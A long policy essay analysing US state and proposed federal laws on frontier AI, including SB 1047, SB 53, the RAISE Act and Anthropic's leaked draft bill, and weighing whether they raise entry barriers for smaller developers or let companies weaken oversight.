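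A company just above the threshold for regulation could challenge the leaders, but a compliance cost of 2 percent would rarely decide whether it survives. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to the text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024). For a company training one such model a year, spending $10 million on compliance would add at most a tenth to the training bill. The price of computing power keeps out many more companies than compliance would.

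Legislators can also reduce the sudden increase in burden at the revenue threshold by phasing in duties as revenue grows, or by funding oversight with a fee proportional to revenue. A 0.1 percent fee would be $65 million for a company with $65 billion in revenue and $500,000 for one at the $500 million threshold.

### What the state laws require

SB 53, the California law that Anthropic backed in 2025, has an exemption like this. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, a cutoff known as a compute threshold. A "large frontier developer" must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The law counts affiliates' revenue, so a large company cannot avoid that category by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

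A frontier developer below the revenue line still has some duties. It must publish a short report with each new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses, and report serious safety incidents. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or silence whistleblowers. Only large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments, and tell the state about risks from models they use internally, and only they face the law's civil penalties.

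New York's RAISE Act started with a different test, defining a large developer partly as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing, according to the New York State Senate. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, but objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. She had already agreed changes with the legislature, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that these replaced the spending test with a revenue test. The change helps a laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue.

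The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) uses the same two thresholds as SB 53. It also forbids large developers to operate a frontier model in New York until they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the supervising office's costs. This requirement is closer to a register than a licence, because the Act gives the office no power to turn away a developer that files correctly and pays. The Act sets the fees "pro rata" without specifying in proportion to what. Equal shares would burden a company just above $500 million in revenue the most, which shares based on revenue would avoid.

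| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (enacted 2025) | RAISE Act (in force January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Who has the full duties | Every developer of such a model | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Duties before training | Security measures, a shutdown capability, a written safety protocol | None specific to a training run | Disclosure statement and fee |
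| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None | None |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent, where a violation causes harm or imminent danger | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

SB 1047 had no revenue exemption, but its cost line did similar work. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who supported the bill, put this first in his summary for worried readers. As Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047*, the people it concerned were those who trained a model with at least $100 million of computing, spent $10 million or more fine-tuning such a model, or rented out a very large computing cluster. (Fine-tuning means training an existing model further.)

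The bill's penalties also rose with the size of the model. A first violation involving a billion-dollar model could have cost $100 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold and about 0.0015 percent for one with $65 billion. A very large company may treat a small enough fine as a cost of doing business, which is a reason to worry about weak rules too.

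### Which companies wanted these laws

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued in a letter to the bill's author that the federal government, not the states, should make such rules. Anthropic first offered to support the bill if the legislature amended it. After the amendments, Amodei wrote to Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Elon Musk, who ran the rival developer xAI, supported it. Andreessen Horowitz and other start-up investors opposed it.

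Three of the largest developers fought the bill with the heaviest duties. Their opposition is hard to reconcile with the idea that established developers as a group wanted the bill to keep out newcomers. It doesn't rule out that motive for Anthropic, which came close to endorsing the bill, but Anthropic was then much smaller than Google or Meta and would have faced the same duties.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill focused only on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. An exemption that protects small rivals can also leave the public exposed to dangerous models. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

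Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI did not, and asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed up to comparable federal or European arrangements. In June 2025, Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that the first version of the RAISE Act was too broad and that its multi-million-dollar fines for technical violations would endanger smaller companies. A developer trying to burden smaller companies would have had little reason to raise this, although Anthropic faced the same fines and so had its own reason to complain. Both Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support when Hochul signed the agreed version.

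### Which kinds of rule are harder on newcomers

Licensing is the most serious obstacle, because a company without a licence cannot sell its models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the case for licensing in the same year that Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write it, along with academics and think-tank researchers. The paper considered licences only for the highest-risk AI, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. It said that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

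The paper distinguishes a licence to release a model from a licence to develop one. To get a release licence, a developer trains the model and then shows that it meets safety standards, much as a drug company does before selling a drug. To get a development licence, the developer might have to show, before training starts, that it can protect the model from theft and has assessed the risks. The paper's reasons for this earlier check are that someone could steal a model before its release and that companies use models internally first.

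A development licence would be harder on a newcomer, which would need approval before it had a working model to show investors. Waiting for approval would also cost money, which the fixed-cost example leaves out. A start-up that spends $20 million a month on staff and computing would spend $120 million during a six-month wait, while an established developer could keep selling its existing models.

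Anderljung and colleagues warned that licensing could centralise power in the licensed companies, and that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulator has enough expertise. Their suggested remedies include subsidising smaller developers, involving a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, and requiring a waiting period before former regulators may work for the companies they oversaw. The warning counts against the suspicion that industry authors were hiding the effect on competition, but a legislature could still adopt licensing without the remedies.

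Amodei's 2026 proposal would work much like a release licence, because the government could block a model after a third party had tested it. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* discussed this and similar plans from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and repeated the common objection that certification would be much harder for start-ups and open-source developers than for the big developers. How much harder depends on which models need the test and how long it takes.

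Mandatory audits are a smaller obstacle. The work an audit takes depends more on the model than on the company's revenue, so a small company pays a larger share of its income for one. A small company may also have trouble finding an auditor if only a few firms can do the job and they prefer large clients. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030. The delay was meant to give the auditing industry, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called nascent, time to grow. The enacted law dropped the requirement.

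Published safety frameworks cost less and may even help newcomers, who can read how the leading developers handle the same problems. SB 53's findings note that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the law required little new of them. Dickinson worries about this pattern, in which the habits of dominant firms become the legal standard. But SB 53 lets each developer write its own framework, so a rival that builds its models differently can write a different one. The law lists ten subjects that the framework must address, such as cybersecurity and the use of outside assessors, and then requires the developer to follow what it wrote.

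Incident reporting costs little until something goes wrong. A company without security staff on call at weekends would find New York's 72-hour deadline harder to meet than California's 15-day one, but paying for weekend cover is a modest expense for any company that can afford to train a frontier model.

The burden of liability for later changes to open-weight models depends on how a company does business rather than its size. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can watch how customers use it and cut them off, but a developer that has published its model's weights cannot. If the law holds both responsible for altered copies, the open-weight developer carries much more risk. That would have hurt Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, and small companies that build on models they can download for free.

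SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that neither their models nor "derivatives" of them, including copies fine-tuned by other people, posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Responsibility would have passed to whoever fine-tuned the model only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing more than $10 million. Developers could not have used a contract to shift liability onto their users. The bill limited the burden by applying its shutdown duty only to copies under the developer's control.

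Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act makes a developer liable in this way. A closed-model developer that wanted to hurt open-weight rivals would find such liability more useful than another disclosure requirement. Whether anyone should publish the weights of very capable models is a separate dispute.

### Why compute thresholds age

A compute threshold is meant to identify the most capable models, but it does this less well every year. In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's computing, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the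 Chinese technology news site IT之家.

Different counting methods do not seem to explain this. SB 53 includes the computing a developer uses to refine a model after the first training run. A post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, cites McCandlish's clarification that Anthropic's figures include it too.

SB 53 still applies to Anthropic if it has trained even one model above 10^26 operations. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" leaves room for its largest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above that line. But many of the duties apply model by model. A Claude model below the line needs no transparency report under SB 53, however capable it is, while a rival's model above it does. Our World in Data's highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the seven highest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta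 or Google. These comparisons are rough, because about half of the notable models in the underlying database, including many of the newest, have no figure.

A computing threshold can quickly stop covering the capabilities it was meant to cover. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a quarter each year, another invented rate. A capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 6 × 10^24 in two years. If the legislature lowered the threshold tenfold, to 10^25, the same capability would fall below it after log 10 / log 4 ≈ 1.7 years, or about 20 months.

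Companies that are not at the frontier can also reach a fixed threshold as they use more computing. Our World in Data reports that the computing used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. A developer now using 10^24 operations and growing at that pace would reach 10^25 in about 19 months, even if its models were by then well behind the leaders. A fixed threshold can therefore cover ordinary developers while missing more efficient ones.

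Anderljung and colleagues anticipated part of this in 2023. They proposed using computing power only as an initial guide, because better data and new algorithms can also produce leading models. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions by January 2027 and every year after that, but the department can only recommend changes to the legislature. SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the computing thresholds itself. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on carrying out SB 53, still lists which companies to cover among the choices California has to make.

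### Who gains from a different line

Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations for large developers. According to IT之家, McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently, so more of them would come under the rules. This counts against the idea that Anthropic defends whichever threshold suits it, since many of its own models fall below 10^26 and it is asking for them to be covered.

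But the number of models covered is a poor measure of burden. Anthropic already has people to write safety reports and deal with regulators, so each additional Claude model adds relatively little work. A start-up whose only model used 3 × 10^25 operations would go from having no duties to having all of them, unless the rule also exempted small companies.

Sacks raised this objection in October 2026 against a draft federal bill that Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as accepting that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) reports that Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, described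 the draft as a translation of the company's published proposals into legislative language. Sacks's prediction is plausible for the computing threshold, given how fast training runs grow. Whether it holds for the bill depends on how the bill defines a large developer and whether the thresholds in that definition rise over time.

Each of the other measures would favour someone different:

- Revenue favours well-funded laboratories with few sales, and is hard on a large company that earns its money elsewhere and trains one big model.
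- Research spending would catch the well-funded laboratory. SB 27, a California bill introduced in December 2026, would limit how the biggest developers use their computing for AI research. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, it covers only developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year and have trained a model above 10^25 operations. Few start-ups would come near that.
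- Capability is closest to what the public cares about, but a company would have to test its model to find out whether the law applied, and that test is itself a fixed cost.

Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its developer refines it, is one possible measure of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, quotes Kaplan's view that loss is "a far better metric for model capabilities than total training compute". Kaplan also says that loss misses most of the gains from later training, and that a developer can make its figure look worse without weakening the model. A legislature could avoid some of these problems by testing capability only at companies whose spending exceeds a threshold. This would exempt most small companies from the test, including any that had a dangerous model.

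### Evidence from privacy law

The laws on frontier AI are too new to show measurable effects on competition, but economists have studied how a comparable case, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), affected competition after it took effect in May 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. In the week after enforcement began, websites' use of vendors for EU residents fell by 15 percent. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than large ones, and relative concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent.

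Economists usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares. Three firms with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent score 0.38. If the smallest disappears and the others keep their relative sizes, the score rises to 0.53, even though neither has gained a customer. In the study, vendors owned by Google and Facebook increased their relative share. Overall, the changes in vendor use and concentration had faded by the end of 2018, but they persisted among advertising vendors, which regulators scrutinised most.

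*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect on entry. Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store between 2016 and 2019, it estimates that the GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

Both studies support the critics' general point that a rule for everyone can burden small companies most, even if no company planned it. They are less relevant to SB 53. The GDPR applies to nearly every business that handles Europeans' personal data, down to a single app developer, whereas SB 53 applies to the few companies that can afford an enormous training run and imposes its costly duties only on those with large revenue. The studies are more relevant to a broad licensing scheme or a 10^25 threshold with no exemption for small companies.

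An exemption might not remove every barrier for smaller developers. In the website study, small vendors lost ground because their customers dropped them. Likewise, a bank choosing an AI model might prefer a developer with a published safety framework and outside tests, even if the law excused smaller developers from both.

### What would show a barrier in AI

The relevant companies are the smaller ones that train large models and could catch up with the leaders. Most AI start-ups do not train large models, so counting start-ups would not settle the matter. If safety rules keep potential challengers out, some of them should have cancelled training runs, delayed releases or withheld weights, and should be able to show that the reason was compliance rather than chip prices or a shortage of customers. Their accounts would show how much they spent on compliance compared with training.

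Bunching just below the thresholds would be another sign. If several developers' revenue stopped at $490 million, or their training runs at 9 × 10^25 operations, they would probably be deliberately staying below the thresholds. But Kaplan's disclosure shows that the computing figures are easy to misread. A developer may train below 10^26 operations because it has found a method that needs less computation. With only a handful of companies near either threshold, one or two unusual cases could also create a pattern by chance.

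If Congress mandated testing before release, it could make a barrier to smaller rivals much easier to detect by requiring the regulator to publish how long each application took, what the test cost and why any model failed. If a newcomer waited a year for approval of a model no riskier than one that a large developer got approved in a month, that would be strong evidence of a barrier.

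## The opposite charge, that AI companies weaken the rules

Rules must be strict to create a barrier to entry, and the United States has few strict rules on frontier AI. Congress has passed no general safety law for it. Some critics therefore worry more about AI companies using their influence to keep rules weak, missing or unenforced.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that by June 2026 the most demanding bills had failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. Companies weakening the rules would produce this pattern, but so would cautious legislators. The lack of federal rules may also have another cause. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that technology executives were asking for regulation while President Trump and Congress were in no hurry to provide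 it. If politicians are declining to act for their own reasons, the lack of federal rules is not capture, even if it suits the companies.

### Seventeen interviews

Wei and colleagues made an early attempt to find out which kind of capture experts expected. In January and February 2024, Kevin Wei held 17 online interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each with people from universities, research organisations, government, think tanks and advocacy groups. Four were with staff of European or British organisations. None of the experts worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei asked them what AI regulation should achieve and what industry wanted from it, then showed them a table of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

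| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems and remedies policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby legislators directly or through trade associations |
| Academic capture | 10 | Fund or promote researchers whose work may reach policymakers |
| Information management | 9 | Share or withhold what they know selectively |

Most of the experts feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. They described companies trying to shift duties from model developers to the businesses that use the models. They said that in the EU, companies had tried to widen an exemption for open-source models and raise the compute threshold for advanced ones.

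Competition came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted that AI companies were using regulation to keep rivals out. One reasoned that developers had not yet turned their models into successful businesses, which was plausible in early 2024 but is no longer true. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars, and that argument is still persuasive for the largest models.

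A sample this small can show that a channel exists and how it works, but not how common it is. If Wei had chosen the experts at random, 15 mentions out of 17 would give a 95 percent interval of about 64 to 99 percent for the share of such experts who would mention the channel. Nine mentions would give 28 to 77 percent. These ranges overlap, so even the order of the channels is uncertain. But Wei found the experts through lists, searches and referrals, not at random, and the table may have prompted some of their answers.

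Most of the experts did not believe that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. They were describing a risk, and they did so before any state laws on frontier AI existed.

### Counting tactics in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues take a much darker view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, based on earlier research and media reports. They then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 75 of them from Reuters, and found 249 instances.

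The two most common categories were influence over public discussion and knowledge, and "elusion of law", which covers violations and disputed interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The arguments that most often accompanied these tactics were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires a lighter approach.

Birhane and colleagues say they do not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their count can't measure it, because an article that mentions three tactics adds three instances whether or not any policy changed. Reuters also reports what is newsworthy, which rarely includes a regulator quietly ignoring a lobbyist. Birhane and colleagues nevertheless ask policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which the count alone does not justify.

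Some of the tactics also fall outside the two-condition definition of capture, which requires a policy outcome. Breaking copyright law, for example, does not change it. But lawbreaking can lead to capture if regulators fail to enforce the law. One of Wei's interviewees recalled that Facebook had let advertisers target housing ads by race, and said that regulators had allowed such violations for up to ten years because they did not understand the technology. Another worried that AI companies would copy Uber, which disrupted local taxi commissions until they had to legalise it.

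One of Birhane and colleagues' examples comes closer to showing an actual change in policy. They say that the drafters of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, working with industry, weakened it at each stage until human rights protections became optional. If so, policy moved in the direction industry wanted. Participation alone doesn't show that the companies caused the change, and governments that wanted to attract investment had their own reasons to weaken the code.

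### Safety techniques as an argument against oversight

A company can also resist regulation by pointing to its own safety work. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that technologies presented as protective can help companies avoid oversight. Their examples include federated learning, which trains a model on data that stays on users' devices, and synthetic data, which imitates real records. A developer may use either to argue that its work falls outside privacy law. The paper also argues that model evaluations and content moderation can draw regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls.

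The techniques can still be useful. An evaluation may find a real danger even if the company also uses it to argue that no inspector is needed. That argument is weak when the company designs the test, runs it and decides what to publish, because nobody else can tell whether the technique works well enough to replace a rule.

### Lobbying and election money

Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of US lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 percent in 2023 and industry organisations employed 85 percent of them. In the same year, AI companies and their associations accounted for 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

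These figures measure access rather than results, and they treat industry as one group. In US elections, AI money now supports candidates on both sides of the regulation debate. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was giving $20 million to Public First, a group backing congressional candidates who want AI safety rules. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, planned to spend $125 million during the year on candidates who favour lighter regulation.

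The second figure is about six times the first, but neither is a total for its side. The first is a single company's donation, and the second is one committee's planned budget. Anthropic's donation is also industry influence and deserves the same suspicion as its opponents' money.

Political donations don't reliably show a donor's views on AI rules. Elon Musk gave about $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election, according to Birhane and colleagues, yet he had supported SB 1047, the California AI bill that most large developers opposed.

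### Anthropic's draft federal bill

In the best-documented case of a safety-focused developer asking for weaker rules than its public statements suggested, Anthropic shared a confidential draft bill with congressional offices. Politico published the draft on 16 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says Anthropic confirmed the draft and defended it as "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

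Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Anthropic took these numbers from California law. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the privacy think tank FPF, shows that a House draft from June 2026 also largely follows the states' definition of catastrophic risk. The numbers are therefore not unusual, but California uses them to define which risks a developer must assess and disclose, whereas Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce could not use this power to block a model that seemed likely to help someone kill 40 people.

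The Commerce Department could not issue the order itself. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that it would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from any outside evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluator. Judges normally give some weight to an agency's technical findings, so without it, officials who know less about the model than its developer does would have difficulty making their case.

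The court would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. Suppose that wrongly blocking a safe model would cost $500 million, and that wrongly allowing a dangerous one would cost $50 billion. Blocking has the lower expected cost once the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 1 percent. A court that focused mainly on the $500 million would require a much higher probability before blocking the model.

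Calvin's objection is slightly weaker than it sounds, because Commerce would already have had to prove a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and a judge would be unlikely to ignore that risk when weighing the company's losses. But the draft mentions the company's losses explicitly and leaves the risk to the public implicit, which gives a developer's lawyers an argument.

The outside evaluators are the draft's other weak point. They would register with Commerce, examine developers and their models periodically, and report any imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. The developer could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Hashim reports that the evaluators could certify themselves without a licence or any standards to meet, and that Commerce could never set standards for them.

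Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The ban on payment by result would not prevent this, since an evaluator that gives a developer trouble can lose next year's contract. Mowshowitz adds that the developer's chosen evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. A lenient evaluator would therefore leave Commerce without the evidence it needs in court.

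The draft would also preempt state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a 2026 Illinois law, SB 315. Preemption would cover disclosure, evaluators and incident reporting, but not child safety or civil rights, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim says the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, treats state laws much the same way, but that Anthropic's draft would go further by stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that Anthropic's draft would probably make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is under existing law.

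Since Commerce could not raise the standards and the states could not fill the gap, only Congress could strengthen the rules later. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, said that a law displacing many state safety laws should at least create a federal system that can change over time. Anthropic expects AI to advance very quickly, so it is hard to see why the company would want such a rigid law.

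The draft was stricter than the FRONTIER Act in some places. Hashim called it much weaker overall, but praised its security requirements for developers and its provisions for handling models that escape containment and for handling the risks of automated AI research. A company that wanted only to weaken oversight would have had little reason to add these.

In June, Amodei had compared AI regulation to aviation, where a manufacturer has to satisfy the regulator before an airliner can carry passengers. Under the October draft, a developer could release an AI model unless Commerce persuaded a court to stop it. This moves the burden of proof from the company to the government, though Anthropic could describe the draft as a version of the aviation approach because both involve outside tests and a government power to block.

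### Anthropic's defence and its later position

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the critics within days. He said that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas written as a bill, and that the draft left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. Mowshowitz answered that a company's first draft sets expectations for later bargaining, so offering a weak one suggests the company would be content with a weak law.

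Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers, and agreed that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz replied that under the workplace law a court can issue a temporary order before the employer can respond. He thinks AI calls for the same approach, with the model taken offline before the case is argued, because some AI disasters could not be undone.

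Both are worried about a real error. A government that can block before winning in court can punish a company it dislikes, and even a temporary order may do lasting damage to a business. But if the government has to win in court first, it may act too late. One way to limit both errors would be to let Commerce impose a very short block that expires unless a court confirms it, and to require the court to weigh the harm on each side.

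Cimino conceded more on preemption. He said Congress should override state law only narrowly and in return for a very strong federal standard, and that the draft preserved state liability law and whistleblower protections. But he admitted the wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it so that states clearly kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. He also said it was probably time to reconsider the harm thresholds.

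The first part of this defence is consistent with Anthropic's earlier position. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* reported in June that the company had asked Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law. But the October draft is hard to describe as rigorous.

The closest thing to a revision so far is a list of principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November. Amodei called for legislation built on risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside companies, limits on AI systems improving themselves without human control, and a managed pace for the most advanced development. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his position that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas.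 Amodei also says that complying with a safety law should not protect a company from liability. Mowshowitz, who had called the October terms unacceptable, strongly agreed with both points.

In early December, Amodei said that staff had exceeded the scope of their task, turned concepts into a complete document, and written preemption language that was too broad. He had not read the text. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) also reports that he said the company's position on regulation had not changed and that he would personally take part in its lobbying.

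This does not fit easily with the company's first response, which described the bill as the proposals it had advocated since June. If Amodei never read the draft, it is weaker evidence of his intentions. It is still evidence of how Anthropic influences policy, because his staff, not Amodei himself, gave the text to legislators' offices.

### What the draft was for

Critics and defenders have suggested different purposes for the draft, and its provisions fit some of them better than others.

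The draft does not fit well with the idea that Anthropic wanted to keep rivals out. A company with that aim would want demanding audits and an approval process that newcomers could not afford, but the draft allows cheap audits and makes blocking difficult. Only Anthropic's proposal for a lower compute threshold supports the idea, and mainly if the other tests for coverage would bring small developers under the rules.

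Protection against a hostile government explains more. When Anthropic published its June proposals, it was in court fighting the Pentagon's decision to blacklist it as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The administration had also issued an export control directive that led Anthropic to take two models offline for everyone. A company with that experience would naturally want a judge between itself and the officials. Hashim reads the draft this way and quotes Mowshowitz's view that Anthropic worried more about enforcement against itself than about the government's ability to enforce rules on everyone.

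This explanation has gaps. The draft would also have stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending models, though they were not the source of Anthropic's trouble with the administration. Fear of political appointees might explain why the draft would not have let Commerce write standards for evaluators, but it could have put standards in the statute or given the job to a more independent body. Cimino also said that the draft would not replace export controls, the power the government had used. If that is right, the draft would not have prevented the directive.

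Anthropic had also preferred limited government powers before this dispute. In 2024 it proposed that SB 1047 rely on deterrence, by holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes, rather than on enforcement before any harm occurred. Commenters on LessWrong raised concerns about this proposal (*Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*). Anthropic argued that the risks were still hypothetical and that nobody yet knew the best precautions. By June 2026, Amodei was writing that the risks were clearly here, so that argument could no longer justify a weak power to block.

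A sincere compromise could explain both the stricter provisions and preemption, since some members of Congress will not support a safety law without preemption. But the FRONTIER Act, which already had sponsors in both parties, set standards for evaluators, and Anthropic offered less. Anthropic might have judged that FRONTIER could not pass. In his published defence, however, Cimino relied mainly on the merits of the draft's terms and mentioned political constraints mostly in connection with preemption.

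The remaining explanation is that Anthropic wanted less oversight of its own decisions. This would explain the court procedure, the self-certified evaluators and the limits on states, but not the added security requirements. Overall, the draft looks most like the work of a company that wanted real safety duties but not a regulator with much power over it. Staff could have written it with those aims without planning to mislead the public, and a developer that trusts its own judgement more than the government's might see no conflict between the two.

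The company's retreat after the leak doesn't show whether it had made a mistake or been caught, since a company would revise the text in either case. The draft was an attempt at influence that would probably have left the public with weaker protection than FRONTIER, but it is not a case of capture, because Congress has not enacted it.

### When both charges can be true

In October 2026, Anthropic faced both charges over the same document. Sacks said it would burden companies well below the frontier, while safety advocates said it would let dangerous models through. They could both be right, because Sacks was talking about who the rules would cover and the advocates about how well they would work.

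A rule can be both an entry barrier and too weak to protect the public. If an annual audit cost $2 million and the auditor never found anything, the fixed cost would burden small developers most and make it harder for them to compete with large ones, while the public would be no safer.

Dickinson worries about rules that copy the leading companies' practices, and such rules can have a similar effect. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large firms may want them for that reason, and Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalise existing practices. But such a law also stops large developers from quietly dropping a safety practice when it becomes inconvenient, so it can protect the public even if it requires little new at first.

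The charges conflict when critics apply them to the same power. If a procedure makes it very hard for Commerce to block any model, Washington cannot easily use it to keep newcomers off the market unless officials apply it unequally. The remedies can also conflict. Licensing evaluators would address Bullock's complaint about lenient audits but might make audits more expensive and slower to get. Preemption would spare a small developer from following different rules in several states but would remove any stronger protections those states had adopted.

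Anyone who makes either charge against a company needs to name the provision and say whether the company pushed to strengthen or weaken it. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* relays a report from the news outlet Punchbowl that a bipartisan Senate bill on advanced AI was on hold because of disagreements with Anthropic. The sources are anonymous, and it is unclear from the headline whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill, so the report could be used to support either charge.

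## How much AI companies decide for themselves

A few companies can control powerful AI without capturing a regulator if no regulator has the authority to decide in their place. As of December 2026, the United States is close to this situation. No federal law requires developers to seek permission before training or releasing a model, and the Trump administration prefers it that way. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that in late September the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. This preference leaves the companies with the same power whether or not industry lobbying produced it.

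### Who makes each decision

The table covers six decisions about a frontier model in the United States.

| Decision | Who decides | Who can overrule them | Who finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start training | The company | Its board | Staff; outsiders usually learn when the company announces the model |
| Set risk thresholds | The company | Its board; California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but does not choose the thresholds | The public, because SB 53 makes large developers publish their frameworks |
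| Release a model | The company | Its board; no US agency has a general power to block a release | The public at release; federal testers earlier, if the company lets them test |
| Restrict access | The company, or the federal government through export controls | The courts | The users who lose access, though they may not learn why |
| Halt training or use | The company | Its board, or a court | Staff; the public if the company announces it |
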